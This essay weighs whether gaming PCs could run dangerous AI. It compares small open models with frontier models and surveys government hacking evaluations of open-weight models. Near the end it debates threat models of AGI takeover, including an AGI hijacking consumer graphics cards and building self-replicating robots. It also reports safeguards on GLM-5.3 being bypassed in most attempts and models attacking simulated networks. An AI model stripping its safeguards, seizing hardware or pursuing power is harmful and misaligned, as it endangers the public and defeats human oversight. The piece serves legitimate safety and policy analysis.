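Training on many machines is much slower when they are connected over the internet. In ordinary distributed training, each machine works on different text, and before the next step they all exchange and average the changes they have calculated. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, roughly the most that one card can train, each exchange involves about 3 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending that over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take four minutes. Over 300,000 steps, the machines would spend more than two years on exchanges alone. Inside a data centre,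 fast links reduce each exchange to a fraction of a second.

Engineers have found ways to reduce communication between machines. Each machine can take hundreds of training steps on its own before it shares its results, and can compress what it sends. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used such methods to train a model of 10 billion parameters on about a trillion words, with machines on three continents. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of 5 × 10²⁶. The run shows that training over long distances is manageable, but it used data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, so it doesn't show that gaming cards could have trained the model.

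If a model is too large for any single card, home users must divide it between machines, which then have to exchange intermediate results within every step. Saving up hundreds of steps before communicating does not reduce this traffic. Barnett treats distributed training as one of the main ways someone might train a dangerous model on small clusters that governments do not monitor, but he says this would depend on further advances.

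### Finding the method

All these figures count only the final training run. They leave out the experiments done to learn what to train, including failed ones. Even an experienced company gets very uneven results. After allowing for release date and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that the most efficient tenth of major developers' models made at least 41 times better use of their compute than the least efficient tenth.

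Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors differ in the same way. The lifetime anchor covers the computing one brain needs to learn, given a brain that already learns well. The evolution anchor includes the search that produced such a brain, and it is 10¹⁴ times larger than the lifetime median of 10²⁷. Human researchers search far more intelligently than evolution did, so finding a method for AGI should take much less computing than the evolution anchor, but it could still take many times as much as the final training run.

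Some of the search can be done on a small computer. Patel and Han trained 49 combinations of method and data at 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and one RTX 4090 could repeat all 49 runs in about three weeks at full speed. A small experiment would also have shown the value of the transformer. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes the card 12 seconds, the transformer was already about six times more efficient than an LSTM.

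But small experiments can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case someone with a gaming PC would probably discard it. Chinchilla scaling replaced advice from a 2020 study by OpenAI researchers, who went wrong partly because their models were too small. The old and new advice give nearly the same results at the sizes they tested, and the difference shows up only in larger models.

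## What consumer machines can run now

Finding a method and using it to train a model may take far more computing than any home user has, but the trained model is a file. Many companies release theirs as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A home computer's memory is the main limit on what it can do with such a file.

### Memory and speed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, and the computer has to read all of it for each token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits an RTX 4090 to about 60 tokens a second, and a laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB a second to about 6, roughly as fast as people read.

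Besides the parameters, the memory has to hold the supporting software and intermediate results for every earlier token in the text, which the computer stores so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Epoch AI allows 2.1 GB for the software and about 7.1 GB for the results, assuming a text of 8,000 tokens. A model of 27 billion parameters takes 14.6 GB at 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit files. The total is 23.8 GB, which just fits on the 24 GB card. The 32-billion model doesn't quite fit unless its owner keeps the text short or compresses the model further. On the RTX 5090, the successor with 32 GB, the limit is about 40 billion parameters.

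Reasoning models face tighter limits than these because, according to Epoch, their output can average 20,000 tokens. At that length, the stored results take up about 16 GB, which leaves room on an RTX 4090 for only about 10 billion parameters, though engineers have ways to shrink the results.

Quantisation saves space by rounding a model's parameters. Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values, so quantisation rounds each one to the nearest available value, which makes every calculation slightly wrong. Careful rounding can keep the damage small. According to ASCII.jp's *えっ! メモリ64GBのPCで7630億パラメーターのDeepSeekを!?* (2026), the people who compressed a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to an average of 2 bits per parameter say it kept the original's average score on three tests of maths, science and programming. They measured this themselves,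 and three tests are weak evidence of how the model would do on long tasks, where small errors accumulate. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, and a model at 98% finishes 13%.

Many recent models save time by using only some of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters among many small networks, called experts, and a routing network picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer reads 1.5 GB per token, so even the 100 GB/s laptop could write more than 60 tokens a second. The laptop still has to keep all 30 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

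Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a free program that can run a model without fitting all of it on the graphics card. Strata keeps the most-used experts on the card, the full set in the PC's main memory, and a 29 GB lookup table on the disk. The project reports that with an RTX 5070, a mid-range card with 12 GB of memory, it runs a model of 125 billion parameters at 50 to 90 tokens a second. The PC also needs at least 32 GB of main memory. Byrnes argued that most of what a person knows is inactive at any moment, which suggested the same kind of arrangement, and it works well for these models.

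It works less well for the strongest open-weight models, which have between about 750 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, these models take up about 0.75 to 1.7 terabytes, far more than an ordinary PC has in memory. Strata can still run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has about 763 billion parameters, on a PC with 64 GB of main memory and the same 12 GB card. The 2-bit version is 257 GB, so most of it has to stay on the disk, and in the developer's test the PC generated 4 to 6 tokens a second. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that a company called Axel Labs ran the same model at its official precision with one RTX 4090 and a large amount of main memory.

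An owner can therefore get answers from a model of this size at home, but slowly. Current models often write 100,000 tokens on one difficult task, which would take more than five and a half hours at 5 tokens a second.

### From the frontier to a gaming card

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match the abilities of frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given time. It considered only open-weight models that fit entirely in the card's memory at 4 bits per parameter. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the best card on sale and 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it.

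Epoch compared scores on four measures. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. On LM Arena, users choose between two models' answers, and their votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines many tests into one number. For each measure, Epoch fitted one line to the scores of the best small models and another to those of the best models of any size, then calculated how many months separated the lines.

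The average lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, which Epoch summarised as 6 to 12 months. In July 2025, for instance, the 32-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. In June 2024, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, slightly outscored GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and LM Arena. The version of GPT-4 in Epoch's table was a year older. The table lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed.

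Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. Its own results are some evidence of this, since the longest lag is on LM Arena, which has no fixed list of questions to prepare for. The three shorter lags are not fully independent evidence, because one of the benchmarks, the Intelligence Index, then included the other two, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

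Some of the progress came from hardware. EXAONE 4.0 and the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small model with the highest Intelligence Index score in the study, both exceed the 28-billion-parameter limit that Epoch set for the RTX 4090. An RTX 4090 owner was limited to models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which scored 49 on the index, compared with Qwen's 53. But Epoch also left out models that would need main memory as well as the card's own. It thinks including them would have shortened the lag modestly, though they would answer more slowly.

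The data end in August 2025, but later results roughly agree. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis compared open models of under 32 billion parameters and found that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B scored about as well as GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 (HyperAI Super Neural, *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*). Google had released Gemma 4 at the beginning of April, just under eight months after GPT-5. When Qwen3.5 27B didn't write out its reasoning, it scored 5 points lower and used a quarter as many tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged that small models in this mode matched the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year before.

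A different index suggests a somewhat longer lag. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests on a single scale, with GPT-5 at 150. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model of 35 billion parameters that would fit on an RTX 5090, scored 144.9 in February 2026. In Epoch AI's frontier data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 eleven months earlier. The score is uncertain enough that the true lag could be less than seven months or more than seventeen. Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, which may differ from the one people download.

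### Open models of any size

Large open models should trail the frontier by less than models that have to fit on a gaming card. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found an average lag of four months for these larger models since January 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by four months counts a statistical tie as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

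The lag between open models and the frontier also depends on the starting date, so a figure in months means little without the dates it compares. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Its lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release, but about five if counted from just before Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025, when models of GPT-5's class stopped being the best. Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

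Open models are further behind closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public tests. The lag can be measured as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it. In the first half of 2026, the lag was 8 to 10 months on eight mostly private tests and 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. It had been smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and it grew afterwards on both kinds of test.

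The most likely explanation is that developers of open models prepare more for public tests, deliberately or by letting test questions into the training data. But some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers often have outside companies host the open models to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. The nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. By METR's older method, the Kimi K2 model of November 2025 succeeded half the time at tasks of about an hour. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at that level more than eight months earlier.

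### The best small models of late 2026

In November 2026, three small models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Inkling 2 Mini, each scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Qwen3.8 27B fits on an RTX 4090 if the text it processes is short. Nanbeige4.3-33B needs an RTX 5090 or tighter compression.

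Inkling 2 Mini suits laptops better. Its 26 billion parameters take up about 20 GB, and its developer specifies a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory, according to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026). In an offline demonstration, it wrote a working flight simulator on a MacBook Pro in a few minutes. It is a mixture-of-experts model that also passes each token through its middle layers three times, so it does more computation with the same stored parameters. In a research version, the developer found that going from one pass to three raised the length of problem the model could solve without written reasoning from 16 seconds to 37.

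The table compares these models with others on the same version of the index, using scores from October and November 2026. Users of hosted models send their questions to a company's data centre.

| Model | Where it runs | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Hosted by Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hosted by OpenAI | 62 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hosted; weights promised in October | 46 |
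| Inkling 2 Small | Hosted; weights promised in November | 31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Hosted by OpenAI | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | One gaming card | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | One 32 GB gaming card | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | A laptop with 32 GB of memory | 20 |

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives the score for Fable 5.2. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra is its predecessor's score plus the 5-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

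Three months earlier, the distance had looked much smaller. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted in August that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the version of the index used then. That was one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, and he called the result "truly astonishing". In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded about half of the tests. The index now gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Nearly half of the weight goes to multi-step computer tasks, such as changing a program so that its maintainers would accept the change. Under the new version, the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones widened from 3 points to 12, and Qwen's score fell to 20.

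The model's parameters had not changed, so its score fell because the index had changed. Small models may do worse on the new tests because their developers could not prepare for them, or because long and difficult tasks need abilities that small models lack. Artificial Analysis introduced unfamiliar tests and longer, harder tasks at the same time, so we cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right. Either way, the older results overstated what models running on a gaming card can do.

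Results for two other models from Inkling's developer show roughly what such scores mean in practice. Inkling Small scores 13 on the new index and Inkling 2 Small scores 31, with the models that run at home in between. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the older model completes 5% of programming tasks to a maintainer's standard and the newer one 25%. The share rises from 5% to 46% on routine office work in business software, and from 34% to 56% on research-level physics. But the newer model completes only 13% of the tasks in a hard test of command-line work, compared with 30% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range hosted model, at a medium setting.

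Factual knowledge hardly improved. The newer model answered 34% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, against 32% for the older one, though it more often declined to answer when it would have been wrong. Hackaday's writer found something similar with the 125-billion-parameter model on his gaming PC. It made mistakes about who had founded Hackaday, and when given more time to reason it got other facts wrong instead, but it was better at finding faults in a program. Both cases fit the argument that storing facts takes parameters, whereas better training can add skill without adding more of them. A home user can partly make up for the missing knowledge by letting the model search the web or a library on disk.

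Small models are also slow on hard tasks. Qwen3.8 27B generates about 110,000 tokens per task on the index, which would take 27 minutes on an RTX 4090 at full speed and about four and a half hours on the 100 GB/s laptop. Inkling 2 Mini generates about 152,000 tokens but reads much less memory for each, so the same laptop could finish in under two hours. Under Epoch's 2025 assumptions, the intermediate results for 110,000 tokens would alone fill nearly 90 GB of memory. In practice, the program has to discard older text or use a model that stores less per token.

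Some people tolerate these limits, or even like them. One programmer who pays for a frontier model also uses a local 27-billion-parameter model because it can do the dull parts of the work but needs enough supervision that the programmer has to keep understanding the code.

Meanwhile, models well below the top of the small class have been improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists K2 Horizon 7B at 263 on the separate Progress Index, which tracks ability over time. That puts it ahead of Gemma 4 31B, which scores 254 and had roughly matched GPT-5 in April. At 4 bits, K2 Horizon's 7 billion parameters take up less than 4 GB, which many ordinary laptops can hold. By these scores, ability that needed a data centre in August 2025 was available on a gaming card eight months later and on a modest laptop by the end of 2026. Results on the new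 index are a reason not to take that comparison literally for long tasks, but the change is rapid even after allowing generously for this.

### What the machine costs

Epoch put the price of an RTX 5090 graphics card at under $2,500 in 2025, not including the rest of the PC. Hardware that can run larger models is much more expensive. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 800 billion parameters, adapted for Apple's desktop computers. These computers suit large models because the graphics processor shares the main memory instead of having its own small memory. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that the model needs 1 TB of memory, which four linked Mac Studios with 256 GB each could provide for roughly $38,000.

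The set costs $38,000, about the price of a new car, and requires no special licence or data centre. A small business or a determined individual could buy one, so some hardware beyond a gaming PC is within private reach. But $38,000 is too much for most people to spend on a home computer. Two of the 512 GB version would do the same job, though Apple had not yet announced its price.

People who run models at home mostly do so for reasons other than saving money, such as privacy or having a model that no company can alter or withdraw. Artificial Analysis calculates that, when a company hosts them, Qwen3.8 27B costs $3.53 per index task and Inkling 2 Mini costs $0.59. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.15 per task and scores 8 points higher than either. The price of an RTX 5090 alone would pay for more than 16,000 such tasks on GPT-6 Luna.

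### Whether the lag will last

If the lag stayed at 12 months, a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 would run on a gaming card by late 2027. But the lag may not stay constant. Epoch's own trend lines could not have continued for long. On LM Arena, small models were gaining 125 points a year and the frontier 80, so the small models would have overtaken the frontier within a few years, which is impossible because any model that did so would itself be the frontier.

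The lag also depends on decisions that companies can reverse. Someone has to train each small model and release its weights. Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small as a hosted model and put off releasing the weights, and the makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro had not released theirs when it topped the open-weight ranking in October. The owners of large models can also stop others from distilling them. Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, so the lag may already be longer than published comparisons show.

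This record gives some indirect support to Byrnes's claim about AGI. Language model capabilities have gone from the frontier to a single graphics card in about a year, well within the three years he allows for making AGI software efficient. But many companies already understood the general method behind these models, and the tests could measure their abilities. The size of the first AGI would also matter. Gemma 2 had about one sixty-seventh as many parameters as Epoch lists for GPT-4. If the first AGI had 20 trillion parameters, the same reduction would leave about 300 billion, more than seven times what fits on an RTX 5090.

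## When one cheap machine would be dangerous

A chess program on a home computer can beat any human player but cannot hurt anyone. WannaCry, a computer worm with no general intelligence, spread to more than 200,000 computers in 2017 and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A program therefore doesn't need general intelligence to be dangerous. If a gaming PC could run an AGI, the danger would come from particular things the AGI could do, and a program might be able to do some of them long before it could do everything a person can.

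In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes finds it plausible that an AI could pass the Metaculus test of parity with humans even if building one that could directly threaten humanity's survival would still require a complete change of method. He worries about the ability to work out how to do a task one doesn't yet know how to do. In 2023 he thought people were still better at this than AI, and that the difference had little to do with how much knowledge either had stored.

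### Barnett's definition

Barnett wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI later, so he counts systems as dangerous well before they could cause a catastrophe themselves. He calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help someone develop another system that can. He also includes any system that someone could modify to do either.

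Counting indirect harm makes the threshold for a dangerous model much lower. Byrnes's example of direct harm is an AGI that arranges a pandemic, which he thinks requires roughly von Neumann's scientific ability. Barnett would count a model as dangerous even if it knew no biology but was good at AI research, because it could help to build such an AGI. Barnett would also count a model that became good at AI research only after some further training.

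Barnett's definition doesn't limit how much a system can be modified. With enough further training, any large network could become dangerous, including one that started with random parameters. The definition needs such a limit to distinguish one class of systems from others. For an open-weight model, a reasonable limit is the modification its users can afford, which includes some fine-tuning on a single gaming card.

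Even so, Barnett would let people keep running the models that existed when he wrote in August 2026, because he judges that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, no home computer at that time was running anything that met his definition.

A program can also meet the definition without being an urgent threat on one machine. Barnett argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running. But new methods need testing, and one gaming card can run only small experiments, whose results sometimes don't hold for large models. The same program in a data centre could test them at full size. Hardware therefore affects the danger from an automated researcher much more than the danger from, say, a program that can already break into a bank.

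### Hacking tests of open models

The best measurements of a dangerous ability in open-weight models concern hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from problems for technically minded beginners to problems that usually need ten years' experience. The other is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. The main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

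GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the range it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag for both open models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But this understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the range, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

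Zhipu launched a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with closed models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from hacking tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimates a shorter lag.

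| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber ranges | More than 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST's assessment | About 4 months | The Straits Times |

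A model that trails the leading ones by months can still be much less capable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with AISI. K3 scored 32% on a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). Those scores include credit for partial progress. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is being able to run any code on the victim's machine, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

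How GLM-5.3 compares with other models also depends on the task. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and kept from general release because of its hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, according to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment whose scenarios were not identical.

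These results are compatible, because attacking one flaw takes less work than carrying an attack through a whole network, and Astra is a newer model than Mythos. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warning people about open ones, but NIST also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

Safeguards add little protection once a model's weights are public. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can no longer monitor or ban users.

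### From these models to a gaming card

None of the open models in these tests fits on a gaming card. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, which would fill 42 RTX 4090s. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 TB and need 59 cards, not counting working memory. A PC can run a model in GLM-5.2's class by leaving most of it on disk, as Strata does, but only at a few tokens a second.

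Most people who wanted to use such a model would rent the hardware. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on a range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. A home machine's advantage is privacy, because no hosting company can notice what the user is doing and cut them off.

These tests therefore don't measure how well a model that fits on one card can hack. Small models trail the frontier by roughly 6 to 12 months on general benchmarks, but applying that lag to hacking would be a guess. The ranges require long chains of correct steps, where small models have looked weakest. CyberScoop reports researchers' warnings that a cheaper "middle class" of models may be the greater threat in the long run. But its examples include GLM-5.2 and hosted models such as Claude Opus 4.7, so the models in this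 class aren't necessarily small enough to run on a gaming PC.

The evidence is thinner for biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the leading models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with. But AISI warns against applying its estimate of how far open models lag in hacking to other abilities, so these findings don't establish that open models will soon give dangerous advice at an expert's level. Even with good advice, an attacker would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

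### Absolute and relative ability

If a gaming PC can run a human-level AGI, a data centre can run something far more capable. Some people conclude that the PC hardly matters, because responsible companies and governments would always have better systems and the balance of power would stay on their side.

Byrnes replies that the argument assumes the powerful will use their systems to protect everyone. He compares this with gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a virus or bacterium more infectious or deadly. He would like governments to ban it. Many people are clever enough to see the case for a ban and many institutions are strong enough to impose one, but most of them are not trying, a few have tried and failed, and some make matters worse. An organisation with obedient AGIs might similarly neglect the world's defences, or it might find that attack is easier than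 defence.

He therefore judges the ability to cause a pandemic in absolute terms, not relative to other AIs. A more capable system elsewhere doesn't prevent a pandemic unless somebody has used it to prepare. He guesses that one or a few AGIs as capable as von Neumann could probably arrange for a new deadly disease to be made and released.

I think "absolute" is slightly the wrong word, because how much ability an attack takes depends on the defences it meets.

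In AISI's cyber ranges, better defences raised the ability an attacker needed, but not beyond that of the newest models. "The Last Ones" has a deliberately planted path through it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. AISI later built a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted path and much better protection. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed there every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

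The danger therefore depends on how an attacker's AI compares with the defences in place, which may be far worse than the best AI could make them. Byrnes's reply works better for pandemics than for hacking. A stronger model can help a great deal against hacking, because defenders can use it to search their own software for flaws and send a repair to millions of machines within days. Against a disease, a stronger model might design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test it, make it and give it to everyone.

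### If the first AGI needs a data centre

Another objection is that AGIs running on PCs would be dangerous but would arrive too late to matter. On this view, the first AGI would be so inefficient that it could barely run on the world's largest cluster. By the time an AGI could run on a PC, either the first AGIs would already have killed everyone, or people would have AGI helpers that do what their operators intend and could advise on the problem.

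Byrnes doubts that the first AGI must appear on a giant cluster. A startup or university group might find a method whose results improve much faster with added computing than those of today's methods. They might bring it to human level on the machines they already had, before adapting it to run across a giant cluster and raising the money for one. He also thinks people should consider now what would happen after AGIs arrive, even if they expect AGIs to be helpful.

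The story about the university group is possible, but the history of language models makes it less likely. Their new abilities have mostly appeared first in expensive systems, and some of the most valuable improvements in method help most at large scale. The story requires a method that breaks this pattern. His point about helpers is stronger, but however good their advice, governments would still have to decide whether to search private homes for graphics cards.

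Byrnes also asks whether an AGI could do without people, which neither objection addresses. An AGI that sought power over the long term would have less reason to start a pandemic if it needed a working civilisation to supply electricity and replacement chips. Byrnes imagines an otherwise empty Earth with one AGI server, one solar cell and one remote-controlled robot. The robot builds a crude second robot from salvaged car parts, the two build more, and the number keeps doubling. This works only if controlling each robot takes few chips, which is more feasible if one AGI can supervise several robots that handle simple movements by themselves.

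Byrnes leaves open how such robots would make new chips, which is probably the hardest part. Also, an AGI that depended on civilisation would have a reason to preserve it only if it cared about its own future. A person could still use an AGI to do harm, and an AGI could still pursue a short-term goal regardless of what came after.

### One copy or thousands

A human-level AGI that ran at human speed and never rested could work 168 hours a week, about as much as four people in full-time jobs. At a fifth of human speed, the figure Byrnes uses for his 2033 PC, it would do about 34 hours of human work a week. A thousand PCs, each running an AGI at human speed, would match more than 4,000 full-time workers. Whether one machine is dangerous therefore depends partly on how much harm a handful of very able people could do.

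On problems that need long reasoning, large clusters can also try many approaches at once, and they can often run a single copy of a model faster by spreading it over chips that read their memory at the same time. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, which is about 1,300 tokens a second. If a model of the same ability fitted on an RTX 4090 and handled 60 tokens a second, the run would take two weeks. It would take less time if the model only had to read many of those tokens, since computers can read many tokens at once.

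Two weeks would matter in a race against defenders who were repairing their software, but it would not stop a patient attacker. The computing was also inexpensive, at $168 for the median run. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The larger obstacle for a PC owner is getting a model good enough to use the time. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11, then made no further progress, although it had tokens left. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

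The models' behaviour on Zero Energy is also relevant to the ability Byrnes singled out in 2023. AISI gave them only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. So some hosted models can now work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, at least in hacking. The test had no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. It still regards the results as a minimum, because the models could do better with better tools or a larger budget.

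Repeated attempts can partly make up for an unreliable model. If Kimi K3's true success rate on "The Last Ones" is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Because the test had only ten runs, the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. Failed attempts on a real network could also alert the defenders, which the range did not simulate.

Taking over the world would be a much bigger task than breaking into a company, and Cannell has argued that it would need far more computing than exists. He was criticising the idea that an AGI could rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence that outthinks all of humanity. He supposed that matching one human brain takes ten graphics chips and ten kilowatts. Matching ten billion brains would then take 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's total energy use. Even if nanotechnology made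 computers a million times more efficient, matching that many brains would take the equivalent of 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts.

The weak point in Cannell's estimate is the figure of ten billion minds. Most people do work unrelated to a struggle for power, large groups coordinate badly, and at many tasks no number of average people can replace one expert. One critic thought the figure was at least 100,000 times too high. That would leave at most 100,000 minds, which at Cannell's rate would need up to a million chips and one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Cannell accepted that seizing power would probably take less than he had calculated, because his number was for the intellectual work of inventing a much better kind of computer.

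His conclusion also depends on needing ten chips per mind. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough, the 130,000 or so RTX 4090s sold by early 2023 could run more minds than the critic's 100,000. An AGI would first have to gain control of those cards, so how long it remained a single copy would depend partly on its skill at hacking. The slow connections that hamper training across many homes would matter much less, because each copy would fit on its own card and could send the others messages, as people do. Cannell's argument is a good reason to doubt that one PC could outthink the world, but it doesn't apply to harms that a few capable scientists could cause.

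### The defenders' head start

Closed models usually gain a dangerous ability before open ones do, which gives defenders time to prepare. To use that time, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos.

Finding a flaw makes people safer only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. A large online service can do this quickly, but a small business with old equipment may take years or never do it. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. These networks are the least likely to benefit from a few months' warning.

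Some people think the head start is already too short to be worth protecting. Lawfare agrees that "the genie is out of the bottle", and cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an earlier Chinese model. On structured security tasks, Kimi 2.5 was competitive with closed models only one or two months older. But it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, skills that matter more to a real attacker, so the head start was longer where defenders most needed it.

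Defenders may also have to do more work in the same number of months. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability since April 2026 will slow. If the frontier moves faster and open models stay four months behind, each new open model will bring a larger jump in ability. AISI took five months, about as long as the head start, to design, build and secure its Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

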